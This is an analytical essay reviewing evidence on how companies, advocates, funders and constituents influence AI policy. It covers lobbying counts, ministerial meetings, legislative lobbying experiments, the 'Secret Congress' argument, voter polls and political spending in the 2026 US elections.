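Gilens and Page can answer that a voter who gets what she wants only because richer people want it too has no power of her own. That seems right, but their data can't show how often voters are in that position. The study also offers little evidence about quiet politics, because pollsters rarely ask about issues that few people have heard of.

The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests how both studies could be right. A few well-established groups may regularly get their way even though total spending on the two sides cancels out. If so, which few organisations officials always call matters more than how many lobbyists work on AI.

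### What AI policy experts feared

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 to look for regulatory capture in AI. They count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. Harm to the public interest is hard to check because the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

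Most of the experts didn't think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules, or none. Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, though critics of safety regulation often accuse large AI companies of wanting strict rules to keep out small rivals. One of the three thought this made no sense when a single training run might cost a billion dollars, since the price already keeps small rivals out.

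In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts described companies influencing what policymakers discuss. For example, companies warn that regulation will let China win, or publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for a law. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews, and influence through universities, which need the companies' money and computing power, came up in 10. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details because they know more of them, and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Another expert thought that politicians enjoy being close to a famous chief executive.

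Much of this is the deference Culpepper described, applied to a new industry. But the interviews record what experts believed, so they can't show how far any of these tactics changed a policy. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, and the researchers found some interviewees through their own contacts. The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on such models.

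### Counting lobbyists and meetings

Companies have the most AI lobbyists. The consumer group Public Citizen counted 3,570 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2025, which was 26% of all registered lobbyists and 168% more than in 2022 (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 of them, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. Of the hundred organisations with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were companies or their trade groups.

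The pattern is similar in Britain. For an assessment of ControlAI that also looked at its opponents, lgonza and a co-author reviewed ministers' published meetings from October 2024 to December 2025. They found 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters. Ministers at the lead department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, held 314 of these, or about five a week. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined and none for ControlAI.

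These figures warrant some caution. A department with 314 industry meetings and 28 others would have a ratio of about eleven to one, so the 8.7 must come from a different way of counting. The two researchers are also allies of ControlAI, though they acknowledge that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. The true totals are probably higher, because ministers don't publish their informal conversations or their advisers' meetings.

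Even a perfect count of meetings would be a poor measure of influence. Google's 37 meetings might have been about hospital software or the site of a data centre. A company may ask for many meetings because a minister keeps rejecting its proposals, while one the minister trusts needs only one meeting. Two companies may have argued for opposite policies, yet both their meetings count as "industry". And if a company persuades officials to drop an idea before they announce it, no record will show that they dropped it.

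American lobbying reports also give few details about what lobbyists do. In *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier examines one from late 2024, which shows that Microsoft paid a Washington firm $60,000. The firm listed AI in the same sentence as cloud computing, privacy and government surveillance. The report names the three lobbyists and where they used to work, but not whom they met or which subject they spent their time on. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also mentioned dinners and other social events, which don't appear in such reports.

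### What companies put in writing

When a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can send written comments, and the agency generally publishes them. Some scholars fear that companies use comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that only companies can produce. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this concern in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They used language models to identify the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

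Companies cited fewer sources than almost everyone else. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research papers at about eight times the companies' rate. Companies weren't especially likely to cite themselves, but 64% of their own papers that they cited were preprints, which other scientists had not yet formally reviewed.

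Companies don't seem to be overwhelming regulators with research, at least not through this channel. Trade associations may be arguing part of the companies' case for them, since the associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. A company can send a short letter saying what it wants and leave the legal argument to its association.

The study didn't measure whether agencies followed anyone's advice. Tran and colleagues mention research on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the instances where they referred to comments. A company that cites little may also have made its case in a meeting. Outsiders can read public comments more easily than any other part of quiet policymaking, so companies have good reason to save their best arguments for elsewhere.

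### Insiders with outside money

Charities and foundations pay for some of the fellows who work on AI policy inside government, because congressional offices and agencies often can't afford technical staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known of these fellowship programs in AI. Much of its early money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

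In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), critics of such schemes said that the fellows drew Congress's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also suspected that licensing rules for powerful models would protect the leading companies, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor. Horizon denied pushing an agenda.

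Both sides have a point. An office with no technical staff will probably get its expertise from a company, and a fellow may be the only person there who can tell when a lobbyist is exaggerating. But voters didn't choose the fellow or the foundation, and few know either exists. Some of the research on capture also comes from institutions that foundations fund. When Wei and colleagues published their study, Wei was a technology policy fellow at RAND, a research institute that has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise within government, which would make officials less dependent on both companies and foundations.

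Philanthropy and industry can be hard to separate. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office. The office's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. At the time, Schmidt had invested in several AI companies, including a defence contractor.

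He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president from 2018 to 2021. Its other members included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon. US law requires advisory committees to meet in public, but the commission at first refused to open its meetings or release its records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), where Winters worked as a lawyer, sued, and a court ordered the commission to do both. The records included a presentation that described AI policy as a contest with China that America was losing because it was adopting AI too slowly.

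Opening the meetings doesn't seem to have changed the result much. EPIC asked the commission to recommend binding limits on AI, but by Winters's account the final report focused on increasing research funding and competing with China. The commission later boasted that its work had inspired hundreds of bills. Winters writes as an employee of the group that sued, so he isn't a neutral judge of the report. Still, the case shows that meetings can be open without drawing much public attention, because few people had a reason to use the right to watch that the court had given them.

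### Are safety advocates now insiders?

Leicht replies to warnings about industry influence that safety advocates now have a good deal of money and people in useful positions. If he is right, quiet politics needn't favour the industry, and advocates who call for public pressure may be giving up a contest they could win.

The counts don't support him if he means the two sides are equal. Nine in ten of the top employers of AI lobbyists are corporate, and ministers in Britain's lead department hear far more from the industry than from anyone else. Safety funders have also spent much of their money on research. Green-Lowe estimates that there are three researchers for every advocate, so a large safety budget may pay for relatively few meetings with policymakers.

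Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side with more lobbyists and money wins only about half the time. Advocates need allies among mid-level officials and someone who can draft for them, and a well-placed policy fellow can help with both. They can also work with a company, as citizen groups did with telephone companies. Anthropic, for example, has supported some safety rules that other developers opposed. When businesses are divided like this, officials can side with the safety experts without defying the whole industry.

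Advocates' influence is less secure than a company's, however. A fellow's influence lasts only as long as the fellowship and depends on an official who may lose office, while Microsoft will still have lobbyists after the next election. Advocates also usually want new rules, so they lose when action is delayed.

A proper test of Leicht's reply would be a policy that safety experts wanted, the major companies all opposed and voters ignored. None of these studies examines such a policy. The American chip controls of 2022 come fairly close, since they cost Nvidia sales and few voters noticed them, but other companies had much less to lose, and the officials who wrote the controls were worried mainly about China's military.

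## Whether briefings and constituent pressure change what lawmakers do

When the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, everyone who had opposed the moratorium could claim some of the credit, from advisers who had briefed senators' staff to organisers who had arranged phone calls.

A claim that a group decided a vote, or that it made no difference, can be true and still be useless to a funder. Suppose a bill passes by one vote after an adviser wins over one senator and a phone campaign wins over another. The bill would have failed if either had not acted, so each can claim full credit. Now suppose the bill passes with ten votes to spare after twelve groups each win over one senator. It would have passed without any single group, so a sceptic can tell each one that it made no difference, even though the bill would have failed if none of the twelve had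 acted.

A more useful estimate for a funder is how much one more briefing or batch of calls changes what a lawmaker does. Comparing lawmakers who had a meeting with those who didn't isn't enough to estimate this, because the comparison can err in either direction, as Kalla and Broockman (2016) explain in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. If lobbyists mostly meet their allies, the comparison overstates the effect of lobbying, because the allies would have voted that way anyway. If lobbyists concentrate on doubters, it understates the effect, because doubters often vote no even after lobbying has persuaded some of them.

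An experiment avoids both errors by choosing at random which lawmakers to contact. The Scholars Strategy Network, which publishes summaries of academic research, compares this to a drug trial in which some patients get a sugar pill. Any difference between the two groups of lawmakers at the end comes only from the contact and luck. Researchers report a *standard error* to show how much luck could affect the estimate, and the true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of it.

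ControlAI's signature rate of 48.5% among the British politicians it briefed has no comparison group. The campaign could easily create one by randomly choosing which MPs to approach this year and which to leave until next year.

### Emails about AI to every state legislator

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment on AI policy, described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). They and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, roughly all of them, and each office received one of six messages at random. Some told a story, such as one about competition with China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet. The comparison emails gave only some background on the think tank.

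The researchers measured engagement by clicks on the links and by registration and attendance at a webinar for legislators. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison emails, and stories raised it by 34%. Despite the higher figure for stories, the researchers concluded only that they worked as well as expert information. These are relative increases, so if three offices in a hundred had responded to the comparison email, a 34% rise would mean about four.

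Legislators responded to ethical concerns as much as to economic ones. In a later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers say this held in both parties. Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, as did legislators from states that had not yet passed an AI law. Advisers may therefore have trouble reaching the lawmakers with the least information, who may not have staff to read their emails.

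Clicks are weak evidence of how legislators will vote. An assistant may have clicked, and a legislator who planned to fight AI regulation had as much reason to read the fact sheet as one who wanted more regulation. The experiment measured little beyond Alfour's first step, getting a lawmaker's attention. Attention may also be harder to get now than in 2021, since by 2025 the states were introducing more than a thousand AI bills a year.

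### A staff member's briefings

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer reports an experiment on bills for military veterans. A staff member of a state legislature's Veterans Caucus briefed legislators one at a time, and a lottery chose which bills he covered. Briefings raised cosponsorship, in which legislators publicly add their names to a bill, by 60%, or about five percentage points from a base of just under 10%.

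The staff member criticised one bill, which had a drafting flaw. Legislators who heard that briefing became less likely to cosponsor or vote for the bill, which suggests that they were listening to what he told them and not just doing a friend a favour. But the briefings mostly persuaded legislators who already leaned towards a bill and did little to change the minds of those who didn't, so the two groups ended up further apart.

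The effect also spread to legislators' officemates. Most legislators in this chamber shared a suite of offices with one or two colleagues. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, estimates that for every ten legislators convinced by a research report, eight of their officemates were also convinced. In a session of about 14 weeks, the reports began to affect their readers around week eight or nine and the officemates between weeks ten and twelve.

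ControlAI hopes its public list of signatories will work similarly. But officemates had chosen each other and were often friends from the same party, so a name on a list will probably influence a lawmaker less than an officemate did.

### Four lobbying experiments that found nothing

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) later tested whether lobbyists could do what the staff member had done. *The Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. None of them found a significant effect.

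The first took place in the southern legislature where Zelizer had run his earlier experiment, and included 81 members and 16 veterans' bills. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the members, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. Yet the estimated effect of his briefings on cosponsorship was −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. That result is consistent with a true increase of up to about three points, but probably not with one of five.

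The other three experiments took place in a northern legislature, each with about 200 members. A college's lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association of colleges, emailed legislators about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. The estimated effects were −1.4 points (standard error 1.4), −0.9 points (1.7) and exactly zero, because nobody in either group tweeted in the last experiment. Lobbying the same legislators two years in a row didn't help either.

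The researchers suggest that legislators trust a nonpartisan colleague more than an advocate, which is plausible. Their first experiment allowed a direct comparison, because the Veterans Caucus staff member gave other legislators the same information as the lobbyist. The legislators he contacted cosponsored 26.7% of the bills he covered, compared with 16.3% in the comparison group and 13.5% for the lobbyist. But the lottery happened to give him two bills that were popular anyway. After the researchers adjusted for this, his effect fell to 4.0 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could be anywhere from about −2 to 10 points. The gap between him and the lobbyist could also be due to chance.

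The supplementary materials to Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2018) show a similar drop for what appear to be the same briefings, with the estimated direct effect falling from 16.7 points to 4.4 (standard error 3.7) after adjustment for the bills and the legislators. The effect on officemates held up better, at 6.4 points (standard error 3.0). So the best evidence that a briefing changes the position of the person who hears it comes from one staff member talking about veterans in one legislature. Hardly anybody wants to be seen opposing veterans, but some legislators would be proud to oppose AI regulation.

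The null results also have limits. In two of the northern experiments, the comparison group also received an email asking for a tweet, but without the one-page research report, so those experiments tested whether research adds anything to a request, not whether lobbying works. Camp and colleagues cite another experiment, by Christian Grose and colleagues, in which lobbying a legislator's staff raised the legislator's public support by 12 points. The lobbying worked when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner but not when they met in the capitol building. If that result holds elsewhere, a personal relationship matters more than the memo's quality. That would support Charbel-Raphael's advice about building trust, but not his hope that the best-informed adviser will have the most influence.

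All four experiments also came late, when the text of the bills was mostly settled. Camp and colleagues think lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when somebody is drafting a bill or a committee chair is deciding whether to hear it. CeSIA's work on the Hiroshima questionnaire came at this earlier stage. An experiment on drafting would be hard to run, because researchers would need many similar texts and would have to choose at random which ones an adviser could help write.

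### Calls and emails from constituents

Experiments on outside pressure have measured actual votes and found larger effects. In 2011 Michigan was considering a bill that would require public schools to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator's office. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final vote.

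State legislators who were due to receive 65 calls from constituents didn't respond more than those due to receive 22. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that a handful of calls may be enough because state legislators hear from constituents so rarely. He expects a smaller effect on issues that get more publicity or divide the parties.

In an earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire, legislators received about three emails on average and became 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reviews both studies. New Hampshire's lower house has 400 members, each representing roughly 3,500 people, so a legislator might know the person who wrote.

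The post reports that both results were statistically significant, meaning that luck alone would rarely produce them, but that doesn't make 12 or 20 points a reliable forecast. Michigan's legislature has only 148 members, so a few votes either way would change the estimate considerably. Significant results from small studies also tend to overstate the effect, because a small study usually reaches significance only when luck has pushed the estimate up.

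An experiment by Alan Yan, summarised by Camp and colleagues, compares inside and outside contact more directly. A phone call from an interest group's own staff did not make Michigan state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. This favours outside contact, but constituents' calls are still private, and any effect they had did not depend on people reading about the bill in a newspaper.

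The Michigan calls also bear on Leicht's worry about astroturfing. Real constituents made the calls, but only after a paid firm had found them, read them a script and connected them. The calls still seem to have worked, but the experiment didn't test what would have happened if a hostile reporter had told legislators who was paying the firm.

Legislators may respond to calls partly because they don't know what their constituents think. In an experiment whose abstract Washington Monthly reprints, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending plans in 2008. They sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, objected that the analysis ignored the possibility that legislators shared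 the results with colleagues in the other half.

In a different field experiment, Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found that most state legislators didn't care about learning public opinion. The two findings may be consistent, since a legislator who won't look for a poll might still act on one that is delivered to her. If so, AI campaigners would have reason to deliver district polls in person.

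### Donors get better meetings

Money can affect who gets to give a briefing. Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 members of the House, all from one party and none yet cosponsors of the bill, asking each to meet about a dozen people from their district who had given money to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called these people "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents".

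| Who met the group | Called constituents | Called donors | Probability of so large a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

Calling people donors changed whom they met but had little effect on whether they got a meeting. The numbers are small, since the 12.5% represents eight offices and the 2.4% represents three. The result is still striking because the emails differed by only a few words and never claimed that these people had given to the member in question. A company executive who writes large cheques directly to the member can probably expect more access.

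The meetings seem to have achieved little. Nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share in each group, and several of them had never answered the request. With so few cosponsors, the experiment can't settle whether access changes decisions. But CREDO's members and the veterans' lobbyist both got meetings without any visible effect on a bill, so the number of meetings an AI group reports measures its effort and is not evidence that it influenced policy.

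### Whether public talk about AI reaches Congress

A campaign may also work less directly, by changing what politicians talk about. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for this effect in 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 from members of Congress. He sorted the tweets by whether they treated AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or international competition, then tested whether a rise in tweets from the public predicted a rise in tweets from Congress, and vice versa.

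Congress sent more messages about AI in general when the public did. When public messages rose by one standard deviation, as they might in a fairly unusual week, Congress sent about 1.5 more messages than its usual 6.7, a rise of 22%. The effect of congressional messages on public ones was only about 2%. When the public discussed innovation, congressional messages about innovation rose by 20%.

Messages about ethics rose by 13%, but that increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Schiff concludes that the public had no special role in drawing Congress's attention to ethics, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out some role. Messages about competition rose by less than 4%, and he suggests that politicians may follow military and foreign policy experts on that subject.

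Ethics grew from almost nothing to about half of what Congress wrote about AI, while its share of the public's messages about AI barely changed. The public probably didn't bring the subject to Congress by tweeting about it. Academics and campaign groups are more likely to have done so, which gives some support to the view that a small number of informed people can set the agenda.

This study is weaker evidence than the experiments because the timing of the public's tweets was not randomized. As Schiff acknowledges, a news event could have prompted both the public and lawmakers to discuss AI. People who use the hashtag #AI are also a poor sample of voters, since many of them work in technology or are trying to sell it. And more talk in Congress about innovation may lead to research subsidies rather than safety rules.

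CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of research from New York University's social media centre, reports that state legislators follow both national politicians and people in their own states, especially politically engaged partisans. A campaign that reaches only politically indifferent people might therefore gain support in polls without affecting what legislators discuss.

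### From state legislators to ministers and Congress

Most of these experiments involved state legislators who were free to decide how to vote on a bill that few voters were following. Ministers are harder to study this way because there are so few of them. Suppose four officials handle AI, and a lottery picks two of them for a briefing. Even if the two who were briefed end up in favour and the other two against, luck alone would produce that match one time in six. Evidence about ministers therefore has to come from drafts, dates and the memories of the people involved, for example by comparing the Hiroshima questionnaire before and after CeSIA worked on it.

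A minister persuaded by a briefing may still have to keep to the government's line in public. Agency officials don't face voters, and the law limits what they may consider, so a wave of phone calls should affect them less than it affects legislators. If Camp and colleagues are right about trust, a coworker will persuade agency officials more easily than a visitor with the same facts. That would be a reason to put technical staff in government, though nobody has tested it on AI.

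Almost none of the conditions that made the Michigan calls effective hold for high-stakes national bills. A member of the US House represents about 760,000 people and already receives a great deal of mail. Party leaders take positions, and the other side can arrange calls of its own. Camp and colleagues also argue more generally that if lobbying, party pressure, news coverage and constituents' calls all had large, independent effects, legislators' positions would swing wildly from week to week. Since positions don't swing this way, most attempts to influence legislators must fail most of the time.

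Suppose a bill requiring outside audits of frontier models reaches the House, and all but 40 members have decided how to vote. Each of the 40 is as likely to vote yes as no, and the bill needs 24 of their votes. On average it will get 20, and its chance of passing is about 13%. A campaign then arranges 22 calls to each of the 40, or 880 in all. If the Michigan effect held, each member's chance of voting yes would rise from 50% to 62%. That would add 0.12 × 40 = 4.8 expected votes and raise the bill's chance of passing to about 66%.

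A quarter of the Michigan effect, or three points, seems more realistic for a bill that companies are fighting. That would add 1.2 expected votes and raise the bill's chance of passing from 13% to about 23%, which is still a large gain from 880 phone calls. But if the bill needed 32 of the 40 votes, even the full Michigan effect would raise its chance only from about one in ten thousand to about one in a hundred.

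These calculations assume that the 40 members decide separately. If they all wait to see what their party leader does, 22 calls to each may add no votes, and the campaign would do better to find out whom the leader listens to.

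## Whether public attention divides the parties, and whether AI can still avoid it

Members of Congress follow their party leaders most closely on subjects the two parties are fighting over. People who work on AI policy without publicity worry that public attention starts such fights. A senator might support a testing requirement that few voters know about, then have to oppose it once it becomes the other party's cause. Campaigners who draw public attention to AI could then lose the votes they need to pass a law.

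### The Secret Congress

Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias made the best-known argument of this kind in a 2021 essay for Yglesias's newsletter, Slow Boring. Congress regularly passed substantial laws with large majorities from both parties, even though journalists described it as hopelessly gridlocked. In Barack Obama's last two years it rewrote federal school policy, authorised $305 billion for infrastructure and banned plastic microbeads from beauty products. Under Donald Trump it toughened the rules on shell companies and put $35 billion into clean energy research. Few voters heard about these laws. Bazelon and Yglesias called the Congress that passed them the Secret Congress, and argued that it could act because the public wasn't watching.

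Their explanation starts with members of Congress wanting to be reelected. How people vote for Congress now closely follows what they think of the president, so a popular and well-known law with support from both parties helps the president's side. A member of the other party who votes for it helps his opponents, and his own primary voters may punish him, since many of them would rather see him fight. An obscure law does nothing for the president's reputation, so that member can support it on its merits or in exchange for something he wants.

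They therefore advise reformers to keep the president away from their bill, describe it as common sense and help interested staff in both parties. The clean energy money passed partly because nobody called it a climate bill. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who compared politics to a tug of war in which pulling the rope sideways is easiest because both teams are pulling along its length. Frontier AI safety was this kind of issue for years because neither party had a settled view of it.

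Bazelon and Yglesias admit that quiet deals have drawbacks. A large bill to fund scientific research picked up anti-China language in the Senate, which made it easier for Republicans to vote for it. Bazelon and Yglesias also make an exception to their advice: loud partisan campaigning can pass laws if it leads to a landslide.

Some of Bazelon and Yglesias's expectations proved wrong within eighteen months. They listed gun control among the things Congress couldn't pass, and they thought a compromise on electoral reform would probably fail because so many people cared about it. In 2022 Congress passed a gun safety law and rewrote the rules for counting presidential electors' votes. It had passed an infrastructure law in 2021, after reporters had covered every meeting about it. Bazelon and Yglesias could answer that the 2022 laws were much narrower than the bills they had in mind, and that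 the ambitious versions failed as predicted. But their claim would then be the more modest one that attention limits how much the parties can agree on, though they can still pass something.

### What votes in Congress show

The essay relies partly on *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), in which the Princeton political scientist Frances Lee studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 to see whether the parties disagree more when the president champions a measure. Presidents often choose subjects that would divide the parties anyway, so Lee controlled for the subject of each vote and analysed the ideologically divisive ones separately. The parties were still further apart on the president's agenda items.

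Lee, however, measured the president's involvement, not the public's attention. The two often go together because a president's speech makes news. But campaigners can draw attention to something the president ignores, and her results give no reason to think that this alone divides senators. If her results apply to AI, a president's speech about it is more likely to split the Senate than a protest outside Anthropic's office is.

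Her later work with James Curry makes it harder to believe that famous bills must fail. Curry and Lee (2026), in *Congress as Problem Solver*, report that over the past 50 years the average new law passed with 77 votes in the Senate and 78% of the House. They also used leaders' opening speeches and the bill numbers that leaders reserve for priorities to identify 312 majority-party agenda items between 1985 and 2024, of which 152 led to a law. The majority pushed its policy through against the minority without significant concessions in only 14% of those successes. More than half the time, it began with a partisan proposal and then dropped the parts that the other side couldn't accept.

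Party leaders had announced these priorities in public. But the large majorities partly reflect the Senate's sixty-vote rule, because a bill that only one party supports usually dies and never enters the average. Lee said in the Niskanen Center's *Compromise Still Works in Congress and with Voters* (2020) that divisions inside the majority party explained about half of its failures, so the other party may have caused many of the rest. Curry and Lee also didn't measure how much voters had noticed each bill, so we can't tell from their figures whether attention changed a bill's chances of passing.

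Low public attention may also be a result of agreement between the parties, not only a cause of it. Lee says reporters look for conflict, so they ignore a bill once the parties have agreed on it. Her example is a 2016 law on toxic chemicals, which one scholar considers the largest expansion of the Environmental Protection Agency's authority in four decades. Environmentalists and businesses both accepted it after about ten years of negotiation. The New York Times mentioned it in nine stories that year, none on the front page. Bazelon and Yglesias would say the law passed because few people were watching, but the agreement may have been what kept attention low.

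Some evidence supports their version. According to the Niskanen Center, the political scientist John Lovett found that media coverage leads more backbench members to intervene in a bill, which raises its profile further and makes it harder for leaders to pass. These members needn't belong to the opposing party, so attention can slow a bill by adding people who want changes, even if the parties don't split over it.

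The reform of the law on counting electors' votes shows how negotiators can handle a subject that has already become partisan. Trump had exploited an ambiguous statute from 1887 when he tried to overturn the 2020 election, so Republicans could easily have seen any reform as an attack on him. Senators Joe Manchin and Susan Collins led a group of 16 that negotiated for over a year. They kept to that one statute and left out voting rights and campaign finance, which many Democrats wanted to include. By contrast, the pandemic relief law of March 2020 grew as each side added its priorities. Republicans proposed $1 trillion, Democrats called it inadequate, and the total reached $2.2 trillion.

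People negotiating AI policy could try either method. A bill that only required companies to report dangerous incidents would follow the first, and Leicht's proposed trade of safety rules for preemption would follow the second. The second is riskier for safety advocates, because the other side gets something it badly wants and may get it in stronger wording.

### What happens when a politician talks about AI

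Those studies concern legislators, while *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) concerns voters. It reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read nothing about AI policy, while others read one of three statements by an invented politician, chosen at random. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs. The pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. Everyone then said whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org and whether politicians should intervene.

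Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed those shares as follows, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The claim in the paper's subtitle, that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people, holds only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles what campaigners say, increased demand for government action and had no clear effect on willingness to sign.

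Support for the more extreme petitions fell too. People who read the optimistic statement became less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, and those who read the balanced one became less willing to sign the optimistic petition. The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs, so the warning about jobs mainly affected optimists. Only about 3% of the sample went on to sign a petition on the website, and just over half of those signatures were for the balanced one.

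These results should worry organisers, because even a successful warning about jobs did not make people more willing to act. Ministers have little to fear from a poll that favours regulation if they hear from nobody. The results are also awkward for Leicht, who expects public attention to pull AI into older political quarrels. In this experiment, the statements drew people towards the middle, and the effects did not differ significantly between left and right. However, the statements increased polarisation among people over 65 and among those whose jobs are highly exposed to AI.

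The experiment is a poor guide to party conflict, though. Respondents could not love or hate the invented politician as they might Trump, and Lee's explanation depends on such loyalties. The effects on policy preferences had also disappeared about two months later, when 2,991 of the respondents answered a second survey. Battiston and colleagues published the study as a discussion paper, without peer review, and did their fieldwork before the data-centre protests and AI break-ins of 2026. An experiment that attributed the same statement to Trump and to a leading Democrat would give much better evidence of whether AI can stay out of party politics.

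### Worry, rules and votes

People can worry about AI and want laws about it without basing their vote on it. Polls on worry, support for laws and voting produce very different numbers, and people on each side tend to quote the number that suits them.

The public is worried about AI. In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 elections, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. A poll for the Associated Press found in September that concern about AI's effects on the environment had grown over the previous year. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), which reported that finding, presents the subject as one on which the parties' voters agree.

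Public support for government action on AI predates the recent attention. In late 2024, when parties in the United States and Europe hardly mentioned AI in their programmes, 64% of respondents in Battiston and colleagues' survey wanted politicians to intervene. The figure covers three countries and doesn't specify which intervention people wanted, so it can't show support for any particular law. But it suggests that campaigners didn't need the events of 2026 to get most people to say the government should act.

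The figures on voting are harder to reconcile. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll in which only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. The October poll that the Cato Institute cited put the share even lower. In NBC's exit poll a few days or weeks later, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*), which together make up the much-quoted 56%.

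Both results can be true. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues a major factor. Somebody who blames a data centre for her electricity bill could name the cost of living as her most important issue and also call data centres a major factor. Christian Britschgi of Reason makes this point and adds that almost nobody would have named data centres in 2024, so even 3% is a real increase. He is probably right about the increase, but data centres still rank far behind prices. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy topped voters' concerns.

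The partisan split over data centres is smaller than the campaigns might suggest. In August 2026 a survey of 1,000 American adults found that 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, as its researchers reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also reports that most Republicans said on election day that they didn't want a data centre nearby, but still voted Republican.

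So attention hasn't put the two parties' voters on opposite sides of this issue. Republican politicians were in the harder position, because their voters disliked data centres while Trump praised them. He said that Americans who didn't want data centres could live in "squalor". Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits. Public opinion had moved him away from a president of his own party before anyone voted. This supports the campaigners' case, since Lee's research suggested that Republicans would line up behind Trump.

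### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on candidates because of their views on AI. Both get most of their money from people who want the technology to succeed.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
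| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

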